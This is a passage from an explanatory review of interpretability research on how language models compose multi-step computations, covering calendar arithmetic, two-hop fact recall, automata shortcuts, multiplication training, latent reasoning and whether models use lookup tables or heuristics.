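Multiplication may help explain a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. The trigonometric identities behind the Clock method require products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and a neuron that multiplies a reading of a by a reading of b is well suited to producing them. Feucht and colleagues suggest only that splitting the readings helps the model combine the inputs. They don't show that the neurons calculate the identities. GPT-J's neurons also aren't gated, so that model would have to obtain the products another way.

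### Gaps in the account

If the circles carry the sum, changing a position on them should change the month in the answer. The researchers trained linear probes on plain additions to find the circles, then used the probes to alter the sum in calendar questions. Changing the sum from 7 to 6 in "four months after March", for example, should change July to June. This worked on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size, and it largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January". Later layers may therefore also use other information about the sum. Goodfire, the company where part of the team is based, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work.

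Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays. The patches between weekdays and additions make sense only if Monday counts as 5, but the steering experiment worked best when Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the second step. The patches show that later layers turn 14 into February, but the researchers did not study how. The model might subtract 12 or have memorised which sums go with which months. The researchers also examined only one model, and only questions that count forwards, so "four months before July" may work differently. Wording matters too, as the model was right only 19 per cent of the time when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

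### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Intermediate results can also be something other than numbers. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first identified the state or had memorised a similar sentence.

Their method found features for "Dallas" that activate features for "Texas". Other features, for "capital", activate a group that makes the names of capitals more likely in general. The "Texas" features and this group together activate features that make "Austin" more likely. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the group for capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for capitals made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The two parts of the question therefore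 have separate effects that combine late in the process.

The researchers then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features in the original sentence, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the sentence still contained the word "Dallas". The later features evidently respond to whichever state is represented, just as the second step of column addition responds to whatever was carried.

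The model also associates Dallas directly with Austin, alongside the two-step route. In the unaltered sentence both routes lead to Austin, so a correct answer doesn't show which one was responsible. After the swap they led to different answers, and the model gave the one based on the intermediate state. This doesn't show that the intermediate state usually contributes more, because the researchers pushed the "Texas" features below zero, which gave the two-step route an advantage it doesn't normally have.

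A model that computes an intermediate result must also avoid giving it as the answer, a problem that does not arise with a direct association. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completed with 27. The features for 4 + 5 raise the score of "9" by default. Other features respond to the type of expression and indicate that a multiplication is still to come. When these are active, the 4 + 5 features also activate features that use 9 as an input. This account comes from tracing the connections between features, and Lindsey and colleagues call it only suggestive of a general strategy. It explains how the model can use one small table of sums both when the sum is the answer and when it is an intermediate step.

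Models sometimes give the intermediate result as their final answer. Yu and colleagues found that errors on questions linking two facts often occurred when features in the later layers raised the score of the intermediate entity above that of the right answer, according to *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In the Dallas example, the corresponding mistake would be to answer "Texas".

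### How often do models take both steps?

A well-chosen example can show that a model composes two facts, but not how often it does. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, were among the first to test this on a larger scale, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They checked first whether the indirect description made the model represent Stevie Wonder more strongly, and then whether strengthening that representation made it use its stored information about his mother. For some types of relation, the model used this route in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, which was also the only one that improved in larger models.

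*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, so that they couldn't have already memorised the answers that depended on those facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew, but they failed to combine two invented facts. This means that knowing both facts isn't enough, and that how a model learned them also matters.

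Newer models do better. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions whose answers are hard to memorise or guess, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. (Rubidium is number 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard.) Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7 and 3.9 per cent for GPT-4. None of the models did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off directly, so Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and he acknowledges a small chance that some reasoning went undetected. The results make direct associations an unlikely explanation, but they don't show what the models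 represent along the way, because the test measures only answers.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked inside language models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. They wrote 18 tasks in the form g(f(x)), where the model receives x and must return the result of applying f and then g. In one, f turns a word into its opposite and g translates that into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, f gives a film's director and g gives the director's year of birth. The prompts contained ten worked examples but didn't mention the intermediate result.

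Each question that Llama 3 (3B) answered correctly received a score of 1/r, where r is the intermediate result's best rank among all tokens at any layer, as measured with the logit lens. A score of at least 0.5 means that the intermediate result ranked first or second in at least one layer, and a score below 0.1 means that it never reached the top ten. In the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse, 82 per cent of questions fell into one of these two groups. Nearly every question about Spanish opposites had a high score, and nearly every question about directors had a low one. Scores differed even between two calculations of the same form, "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double", only one of which showed clear signs of an intermediate result.

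A low score could mean that the intermediate result was present in a form that the logit lens can't detect. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore repeated the analysis with another decoding method, which gave similar results, and tried activation patching. They took activity from a run that was translating the opposite of a different word into German and inserted it into the run that was translating into Spanish. The Spanish word for that other opposite became more likely, as expected if the opposite is an intermediate state. The effect was modest compared with the drop in the original answer's likelihood, and it was smaller in some other tasks. However, the two groups responded differently to patching, which supports the distinction between them.

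Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate result explained only about a fifth of the variation in the model's accuracy. The model tended to skip the intermediate result when a single shift, the same for every x, would move its code for x most of the way to its code for the final answer. This predicted the method better than accuracy did. A model that uses the *direct* method may therefore be applying a general rule or recalling a memorised pair, so a low score for the intermediate result doesn't prove that it uses a lookup table.

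A model can compute an intermediate result and still not use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which the model retrieved the middle entity correctly but its later layers often didn't use it. One explanation, which Pan and colleagues attribute to Biran and colleagues, is that the first step finishes too late. A model that identifies Texas only in its last few layers may have already passed the layers that could have supplied the capital. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying activity from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the rest of the network, which corrected some of the failures.

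The survey also gives reasons to be wary of correct answers. In one set of experiments, accuracy fell to little more than a third when the researchers removed questions that a model could answer by direct association. In another, models that seemed to do several steps of arithmetic in one pass treated the operations as if their order didn't matter, and failed when the premises were reordered. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether language models generally break multi-step questions into steps or learn the combined relation as a unit. On this evidence they do both, depending more on the facts involved than on the form of the question.

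### Steps made of heuristics

A multi-step computation can consist entirely of simple parts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions with up to four steps, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of this person?" Probes could decode the people early in the chain from shallower layers and those later in it from deeper layers, and the models relied on these intermediate results for their answers. Each step is a lookup from one person to another, but every lookup after the first uses the previous lookup's result as its input.

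The arrangement saves a lot of storage. Suppose there are 100 people and 20 relations, and each relation links every person to exactly one other. A model then needs 2,000 entries to cover the single steps, whereas a table of complete four-step questions would need 100 × 20⁴, or 16 million.

The same reasoning applies to the unexplained half of the month calculation. Feucht and colleagues asked 288 different questions about months, but the sums in them range only from 2 to 36. If the second step were a memorised list of which month goes with which sum, it would need 35 entries, and it would still depend on the sum that layer 18 produces from the combined contributions of its neurons. The model would be using a bag of heuristics for the first step and a lookup table for the second, and the whole calculation would still be composed.

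## Why does training produce shortcuts in some cases and steps in others?

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32, enough for the two steps of a calendar question, but a problem with a thousand successive steps won't fit if each step needs its own layer. A model can then compress the problem into fewer steps, do many of the steps in parallel, or write out intermediate results and spread the work over several passes.

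Training adjusts a network's weights to make right answers on the training examples more likely. If two methods give the same answers, training doesn't directly reward one over the other. So the method a network learns depends on the examples, whether training also rewards intermediate results, and how the designers arranged the layers.

The parity of a string of bits shows how many sequential steps a parallel method can save. Parity is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, one could read from left to right and keep a running parity that flips at every 1. This takes seven operations, each of which after the first needs the previous result.

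Another way is to take the bits in pairs and write 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The four pairs give 1 0 1 0, the two pairs in that row give 1 1, and the last pair gives 0. This also takes seven operations, but they form a tree with three levels. One can also count the 1s. There are four, so the parity is 0.

The tree and the count are both parallel shortcuts that give the correct answer for every string. Neither is a lookup table, which would need 256 entries for eight bits and more than 10^30 for a hundred. A transformer can count the 1s in one layer. An attention head that gives equal weight to every position produces the average of the bits, here 0.5, which for eight bits means four 1s. The MLP then only has to determine whether four is odd or even.

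### Exact answers from few layers

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that such savings are available for every finite automaton, in which the current state and the latest input fix the next state:

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after t inputs, σ_t is the latest input and δ is the rule for moving between states. Running parity is an automaton with two states. Applying the formula one step at a time means working out the first 99 states to get the hundredth. But Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can compute the states of any such automaton over T inputs with a number of layers proportional to log T. It can combine the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 7 rounds for 100 inputs and 20 for a million.

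The method combines moves instead of states. Suppose a counter stands on one of three squares in a row, and each input moves it one square to the right or left if there is room. "Right, right" takes it to square 3 from any square. "Right, left" returns it to where it began if that was square 1 or 2, and takes it from square 3 to square 2. Making the first pair of moves and then the second therefore always leaves the counter on square 2. A network can work out the effects of both pairs at the same time, because neither calculation requires it to know where the counter is. Its intermediate results represent what a run of moves would do from any square, rather than the counter's position after each move.

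For many automata, the number of layers needn't grow with the length of the input. Liu and colleagues showed this using the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks an automaton down into simpler parts, much as one can factor a whole number into primes. If the parts are all simple counters and resettable memories, mathematicians call the automaton solvable, and the number of layers needed is at most proportional to |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. However, the width needed can grow exponentially or faster with the number of states. Some automata need much smaller networks. Two layers are enough for the counter on a row of squares, however long the row is.

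An automaton that tracks five objects through arbitrary shuffles isn't solvable. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate it on arbitrarily long inputs, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which theorists believe to be different, are the same. The limit on width matters because a network of unlimited width could store the answer to every possible sequence as a lookup table.

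Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, calculated what it costs to have too few layers. Their networks receive k operations and have to output the single operation that they add up to. The operations come from a group, which is a set of reversible operations that one can combine, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle or additions on a clock. A network with one hidden layer has to deal with all k inputs at once. Its neurons can only add up their inputs and then apply a fixed function to the total, whereas the answer depends on products of the inputs. Neurons that square their totals can get round this for two inputs:

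xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

The corresponding formula for k inputs needs twice as many neurons for every input added. To add k numbers on a clock with n hours, the researchers' solution uses

H = (k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × ⌊n/2⌋

neurons, where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. With n = 10, that is 30 neurons for two numbers, 5,760 for eight and about 55 million for 20. The results of 2,205 training runs were consistent with this growth.

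Extra layers remove the problem because the operations can be grouped in any way without changing the result, so ((ab)c)d equals (ab)(cd). Marchetti and colleagues constructed a recurrent network, which applies the same layer again for each new input, that combines k operations in k steps without needing more neurons for longer sequences. They also constructed a deeper network that combines neighbouring pairs at each layer and needs about log₂ k layers. They didn't prove that training finds either solution, though the recurrent networks they trained showed some of the expected structure.

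### Learning only part of an exact method

Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds parallel shortcuts. They trained transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences. No network was trained on more than a million sequences, a tiny share of those possible, so memorising whole sequences can't explain the result. Automata in which the order of the inputs matters tended to need more layers, as the theory predicts. However, training was unstable, and many runs did much worse than the best.

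The successful networks were brittle. In the training strings for parity, 0 and 1 were equally likely. When the researchers made 1s more or less common, accuracy fell, and the errors occurred on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training. A network that counts the 1s and has memorised which counts are odd would be expected to fail this way. A string of 100 random bits contains between 35 and 65 1s more than 99 per cent of the time, so such a network would see almost no training examples with 20 or 80. The networks also failed on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM, which reads one bit at a time, kept perfect accuracy in both tests. It only has to learn how to update two states, and every training string trains it on both.

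Counting is an exact method, but the networks had learned only as much of it in training as ordinary strings require. Liu and colleagues point out that a partly learned parallel shortcut can fail in the same way as a shortcut feature, because it too depends on what was common in the training data.

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) report in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* that a poor method can also get in the way of later learning. They compared two older transformers, BERT and ALBERT. Each layer of BERT has its own weights, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it repeats one operation like a loop in a program. The models had to follow a chain of statements presented in shuffled order, such as "a is up", "b is the opposite of a" and "c is the same as b".

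Both models trained on chains of four variables and learned to get the fourth right every time. On chains of six, BERT did no better than chance on the fifth and sixth variables, while ALBERT could continue past the fourth. Both models then trained on two more versions of the task, with the same structure but different symbols. ALBERT learned each new version faster than the last. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and in one of four runs it never learned the new versions.

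To find out why, Redman and colleagues looked at smaller versions of the two models with six layers and one attention head in each. In ALBERT, each statement mostly attended to the one before it in the chain, as a loop would require. In BERT's later layers, every statement attended to a single token in the first statement. These patterns fit the difference in performance, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown the patterns cause it. ALBERT's smaller number of trainable weights doesn't seem to explain its advantage, since earlier researchers had found that a BERT with about as many weights couldn't learn even the original task.

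ALBERT's method also had limits. Both models completely forgot the earlier versions as they learned new ones, unless the researchers mixed in at least 1 per cent of the old examples. Even then, neither could reliably handle chains that combined symbols from different versions. The small ALBERT got the fifth variable right in nearly 60 per cent of such chains, compared with 85 per cent when it trained on combined chains from the start. Introducing the combinations gradually closed most of this gap for ALBERT but not for BERT, whose first solution seems to have become entrenched.

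Liu and colleagues proved that shortcuts always exist, but by "shortcut" they mean a parallel method that is exact. Redman and colleagues use the word for a solution that doesn't generalise, and they cite the proof to suggest that such solutions may be inescapable. The proof doesn't support this, because the existence of an exact method is no reason to expect BERT to fail on longer chains.

### New combinations of familiar parts

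A network that has learned separate steps should be able to combine them in new ways. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small transformers that apply a series of functions to a string of six letters. One set of experiments used six functions, each of which replaced every letter with another according to its own random list. The models were trained on 80 per cent of the possible series and tested on the rest. "Direct" models were trained to write only the final string, while "step-by-step" models were also trained to write the result of each function.

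On series they hadn't seen, the direct models scored zero, even when the series had only two functions, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. The direct models were at least 90 per cent accurate when they applied familiar series to new strings, so they hadn't just memorised their training examples. They had apparently learned each series as one function, without learning its parts in a form they could use elsewhere. This is like a direct association, but it links a series of instructions to a general rule rather than a question to an answer.

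Direct models scored much higher in a second set of experiments, which used functions such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or returning the most frequent letter. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to series that look different but compute the same function. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking that letter first and then sorting it. The researchers grouped the series into families whose members gave matching outputs on at least 1 per cent of strings. Direct models were right 70 per cent of the time when every test series had a family member in the training data, but 4 per cent of the time when no family appeared in both training and testing.

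The result depends heavily on how a family is defined. When two series had to match on 95 per cent of strings to count as related, direct models scored 84 per cent on series classed as unrelated, because the training and test data still had weaker resemblances. A benchmark that checks only whether the exact series is new can therefore make a model seem to compose steps when it is reusing a function it learned whole. Llama3-8B showed a similar effect when trained to predict the output of computer programs. It improved substantially if the training data included other programs that do the same job as those in the test, and only slightly otherwise.

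Training on intermediate results didn't guarantee success either. Step-by-step models did worse the more the positions of the functions in training differed from those in the test. If a function nearly always comes first in training, the model may not learn to apply it in other positions. These models also did poorly on series much longer or shorter than those in training.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, nevertheless found that a network trained only on final answers learned to compose steps. Their two-layer transformer solves problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", where the sum is modulo 59. They withheld about 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers from training, whether written as numbers or represented by variables. Some variables also appeared on only one side of the plus sign in training. The trained network correctly answered 99.4 per cent of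 problems with withheld pairs, and 99.6 per cent of those with a variable on the side where it had not appeared in training.

The network looks up a variable's value before it adds. In the first layer, attention attaches each variable's name to the number assigned to it. It also copies both terms of the sum to the equals sign. If a term is a variable, the second layer uses its name to find the number. The MLP then adds the two numbers with Fourier features, much like the small network Nanda and colleagues studied.

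Plain numbers and variables go through the same adding circuit. The activity entering the MLP was almost identical for "3 + 4" and for a sum in which variables stood for 3 and 4. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the circuit and gave it every pair of numbers directly, it was right 99.94 per cent of the time. This explains why withheld pairs cause no trouble when they come up as variables.

The order in which the network learned helps explain how it developed separate parts. It learned to add plain numbers in about the first 5,000 training steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400 it rapidly got better at looking up variables, and around step 15,000 it learned to handle the variable b on the side where b had never appeared. Since it could already add, the easiest way to handle variables was to pass their values to its existing addition circuit. The network needed practice with both plain numbers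 and variables. It had to see about a quarter of all possible pairs before it could add unfamiliar numbers, and problems with two variables had to be at least a fifth as common as problems with none.

The contrast with the direct models is probably due to what was new in the tests. Every problem in "Assign and Add" requires the same operation on different material, and the training data include that operation by itself. Pruthi and colleagues tested combinations of functions that had never occurred in training, and their direct models had no training examples of the single functions. Exoo and colleagues analysed only one training run in detail, so the order of learning may be less regular than their account suggests.

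### Recovering a missing rule

A few years ago, researchers had reason to doubt that transformers could compose steps at all. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) concluded that transformers of the time solved multi-step problems by matching them to fragments of computations from training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests the strongest version of this view, that a transformer can only rely on resemblance to its training examples.

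Gray trained a two-layer transformer on rows of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1. A cell's new value is the parity of its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Gray withheld the result for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns throughout training. Suppose the missing pattern is 1 0 1, whose parity is 0. The patterns most like it, 0 0 1, 1 1 1 and 1 0 0, differ from it in only one cell, and all have parity 1. Judging by resemblance therefore gives the wrong answer, and Gray proved this for several standard statistical methods.

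The network got indirect evidence about the missing pattern because it had to predict four successive rows, using its own prediction of each row to predict the next. A wrong value for that pattern led to errors in neighbouring cells one row later. In short training runs, the network recovered the missing value in only eight of 80 attempts. With more than four times as much training, it did so in 47 of 60, although these runs covered only patterns that had failed at first. On a related rule with eight of 32 patterns withheld, it got 96.7 per cent of the missing cases right. When it had to predict only one row, so that no later predictions depended on the missing cases, it got 63.1 per cent right, about the same as always giving the most common answer.

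A second experiment is closer to the others in this section because it withholds a combination of known operations. The network must use the numbers it receives to name two operations, and apply them to a new number. Seven operations gave 49 ordered pairs, and Gray withheld one pair at a time. For the four pairs he studied most closely, the network solved 28 to 73 per cent of the withheld problems when its training included the intermediate results, and 6 to 33 per cent when it didn't.

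These scores are far below the near-perfect results of the step-by-step models, but they show that transformers can do this in principle. Gray says they don't show how often large language models do it. The lower scores are also hard to interpret because some of Gray's operations give the same output for some inputs, as AND and OR do whenever both inputs are the same. A network could therefore get some answers right through the kind of overlap that Pruthi and colleagues found.

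### Teaching a network to store partial products

Multiplication is the clearest example of a network failing to learn steps that it is capable of carrying out. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers of four attention heads each to multiply two four-digit numbers. It had to write the answer from the last digit to the first, without writing out any intermediate steps. Trained in the usual way, on problems and answers, it got about 81 per cent of the digits right but fewer than 1 per cent of the complete answers. A 12-layer network did no better.

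The difficulty lies in the middle of the answer. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the next-to-last and so on, the running sum for column k is

ĉ_k = (the sum of a_i × b_j for all i + j = k) + r_(k−1)

where r_(k−1) is the amount carried from the previous column. The digit to write is the remainder when ĉ_k is divided by 10, and the amount to carry is the number of whole tens in it. For 12 × 34, the first column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The second gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1, and the third gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, for an answer of 408. With four-digit numbers, the middle columns contain up to four products and depend on everything to their right. The digit already written is little help, because it doesn't say how much to carry. The network trained in the usual way quickly learned the two last digits and the first one, eventually learned a fourth,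 and never learned the other four.

Bai and colleagues then trained the same small network on examples that included written working, and removed eight tokens of the working at each stage until only problems and answers remained. This network got every test problem right while writing only the answer. A linear probe also recovered the running sums much more accurately from this network's activity than from the failed network's.

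The network had learned to store partial products for later use. At most positions, each attention head in the first layer attends to just two digits, one from each number, and stores a blend of their codes there. At the position of b₂, for instance, one head combines a₁ with b₁ and another combines a₀ with b₂. The third digit from the end depends on both products, so when the network produces that digit, heads in the second layer read from this position and others like it. The evidence for this arrangement is mainly attention patterns and probes, so it is weaker than the evidence Feucht and colleagues obtained by moving sums between problems.

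The researchers' last experiment did without written working altogether. They went back to training on problems and answers, but gave the network a second task, which was to make the running sum readable from two of its attention heads. The quantity that training tries to reduce became

L = L_LM + λL_aux

where L_LM measures the errors in the answer's digits, L_aux measures the errors in the running sums, and λ sets how much the second kind counts. The network now got 99 per cent of problems right, and it stored pairs of digits in a similar way. Nothing about its size or design had changed, apart from the small attachments that read off the sums. It could have represented the running sums all along, but answers alone hadn't led training to a solution that used them.

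*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how people present the problem. Writing the digits in a single line puts related products far apart. In a two-dimensional grid of products, each step of long multiplication involves only nearby entries, and a network that repeats one local operation needs only 321 adjustable weights. Like the comparison between BERT and ALBERT, this suggests that a network learns steps more easily if its design already matches the structure of the procedure.

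### Writing the steps down

A model that writes out its reasoning avoids the limit on depth. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a result that took all its layers to compute is available to the first layer of that pass. For the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, it could write the running parity after each bit as 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0. Each pass then has to combine only the last result with one new bit. A model with 32 layers that writes ten tokens can do up to 320 layers of processing in a row, although only the choice of token passes from the end of one pass to the start of the next.

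Liu and colleagues trained transformers to solve parity in this way, with a design that made them attend mainly to recent tokens. Accuracy stayed perfect when the proportion of 1s changed and when the strings were longer than in training. This method is slower, because a string of a hundred bits takes about a hundred passes instead of one.

A system that can use thousands of passes can therefore do things that a single pass cannot. A model that writes out a mathematical proof makes at least one pass for every token, and each pass can build on what it has already written. When a two-layer network fails to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, that is evidence about how training shapes a single pass, but we can't use it to judge what AI systems can do in mathematics.

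Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of written reasoning without the writing. In latent reasoning, a model feeds a hidden vector, a list of numbers from its own activity, into the next pass in place of a token. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such method, CODI, in which a single model learns both to write out its working and to answer after a fixed number of hidden vectors. Training pushes its internal state just before the answer to be the same in both cases. They used a three-layer transformer with six hidden vectors and a task that has to go in order:

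s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

The model receives the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, starts from s₁ = x₁, and must output the last s. With two steps, it computes s₂ in its hidden vectors and sends the last input directly to the answer's position, where it combines that input with s₂. Activation patching supports this. After the researchers corrupted x₂, they recovered most of the right answers by restoring the original activity in the first hidden vectors. After they corrupted the last input, changing the hidden vectors made no difference, but restoring the activity at the answer's position did. With three steps, the model computed both intermediate results.

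With four or more steps, the researchers could find only the last one or two intermediate results, even with 31 steps. The missing results did not appear when up to 20 hidden vectors were allowed. So the model seemed to reach a late stage of the calculation without passing through the earlier ones.

Liang and Pan attribute the difference to how much of the past a model can ignore in a given task. If x_t is 10, then s_(t−1) = 3 and s_(t−1) = 8 both lead to 31, since 3 × 10 + 1 = 31 and 8 × 10 + 1 = 81, which is 31 modulo 50. With this multiplier, the 50 possible values of s_(t−1) lead to only five results. Any multiplier that shares a factor with 50 loses information like this, and 29 of the 49 possible multipliers do. On average, fewer than one step follows the last such multiplier in the chain. A model can therefore often do well by combining a rough summary of the early inputs with the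 last few steps.

A prime modulus removes this opportunity, because multiplying by any number from 1 to 40 modulo 41 can be undone and every input continues to matter. The model failed to compensate by working through all the steps. Its accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result disappeared from the hidden vectors. Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced arithmetic with arbitrary functions between a fixed set of states. The model kept the last intermediate result on long chains if some of the functions merged states, but kept no intermediate results if all of them were reversible.

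## Is a bag of heuristics a lookup table?

The arithmetic rules in Llama3-8B resemble a store of answers in some ways. Each neuron pairs a fixed pattern with a fixed vector, much as a lookup table pairs a key with a value. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with "a combination of many memorized rules". In division, some neurons promote a few answers with no obvious connection, such as 4, 5 and 7, as one would expect of arbitrary table entries.

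Yet the same researchers deny that the models rely on memorisation. The two statements are compatible if the model has memorised rules rather than answers. For example, a pupil can memorise the rule that two odd numbers add up to an even number without memorising the answer to any particular sum.

### Keys that match part of a problem

A heuristic's key is a property that many problems share, not a whole problem. One type of rule fires when a number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place, so it treats 102, 112 and 192 alike. Each problem matches many such keys, so the answer never depends on a single row of the table.

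Language models seem to handle ordinary text in a similar way. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al.) examines a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. People who read the passages that most strongly activated each of 160 keys found at least one pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or text ending in "substitutes". A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 key-value pairs. In every layer, the layer's highest-ranked word differed from the highest-ranked word of every single pair in at least 68 per cent of cases. This can happen when many pairs rank the same word second or third. A lookup table can't produce such a result, because it can only return what one of its rows contains.

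When at least one pair did agree with the layer, the word was often a very common one, such as "the" or "of", or the passage was only a few tokens long. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may store very common patterns in single pairs, which would be close to ordinary lookup.

A bag of heuristics can also answer problems that weren't in the training data. The best evidence that networks do this comes from small networks, such as the one Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that others had already trained, so they couldn't withhold any problems. Llama3-8B's training text may well have included most sums of small numbers.

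### Counting entries, neurons and weights

One argument against a table is that the model's arithmetic neurons are too few to hold one. There are s + 1 ways to write a total s as an ordered sum of two whole numbers from 0 upwards. A table of every sum with a total up to 1,000 therefore needs

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,001 = 501,501

entries, while Llama3-8B has only 3,200 important neurons for addition. The experiments used numbers up to 300, which would take a smaller table of 301 × 301 = 90,601 entries, but that is still 28 times the number of neurons.

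This shows that the model can't devote a separate neuron to each sum, but the neurons could still have room for a table. Each of the 3,200 neurons has three vectors of 4,096 weights, two that determine when it fires and one that it adds to the residual stream, for a total of about 39 million weights. An answer up to 1,000 takes ten bits, so the larger table would need about 5 million bits if its entries were in a fixed order. At the usual 16 bits each, the weights take up about 629 million bits, roughly 125 times as much.

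A network can also store a lookup table without giving each entry its own neuron. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites evidence that large networks can store individual training examples in superposition, as overlapping patterns across many neurons. The 3,200 neurons could store a table in the same way.

The count of weights is also an unreliable measure, because the same weights serve other tasks. Two arithmetic operations share, on average, about 2,240 of their 3,200 important neurons, and many may also have uses outside arithmetic. The count also leaves out the attention heads and the first MLP layer, which supply the information that these neurons respond to. The spare capacity makes a table possible, but it isn't evidence that the model has one.

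Measuring how fast a language model's addition mechanism grows with the highest total would be a better test than counting its neurons or weights. Raising that total from 1,000 to 2,000 would increase a lookup table to 2,003,001 entries, about four times as many as before. A bag of heuristics would need about twice as many rules for the range of the answer and no new rules for last digits. In the small networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, far more slowly than a table would.

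### The case for retrieval

Some sceptics think language models do a kind of retrieval without having an exact table. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes them as "n-gram models on steroids". (An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, using statistics from a body of text.) Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored in it, a language model rebuilds text one word at a time, so it can produce new combinations but can't guarantee an accurate copy of anything. Kambhampati calls this "universal approximate retrieval" and argues that people can mistake it for reasoning.

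Kambhampati's best evidence comes from Blocks World, a standard planning problem about rearranging blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30 per cent of the problems. To find out whether it was planning or retrieving, his research group disguised the names of the actions and objects but left the logic unchanged. GPT-4's performance collapsed, while standard planning programs were unaffected. He compares the difficulty of judging such systems to that of judging job applicants by asking why manhole covers are round. The question appears in so many books of interview questions that a good answer mainly shows the applicant has read one.

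The experiments tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so they don't show how well current models plan. The collapse shows that GPT-4 depended on familiar words, but a bag of heuristics tied to those words would have failed too. Llama-3-8B's accuracy at multiplication also depends heavily on whether the problem is in symbols, words or Python, although the model uses many of the same neurons for all three.

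Yetman, a philosopher, quotes other sceptics who go further. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that a model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to respond coherently to unfamiliar inputs. In 2021, Bender and other colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns". Yetman points out that the remark about stitching could describe just the models' task of producing likely text. It conflicts with his view only if it describes their method as drawing at random from a learned table.

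### Yetman's argument against the table

Yetman argues that at least some of what language models do depends on representations, internal stand-ins of the kind cognitive scientists use to explain human and animal behaviour. He gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state R to represent a feature z, but he doesn't claim that all four are necessary.

| Condition | What it requires | Example: a map of Toronto |
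|---|---|---|
| Information | R carries information about z | The map matches the layout of the streets |
| Exploitability | The system can use that information | The owner can navigate by it, not just mop up milk with it |
| Behaviour | Using it makes robust behaviour possible | The owner can get from any point in the city to any other |
| Role | R is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour | The owner's turns depend on what the map shows |

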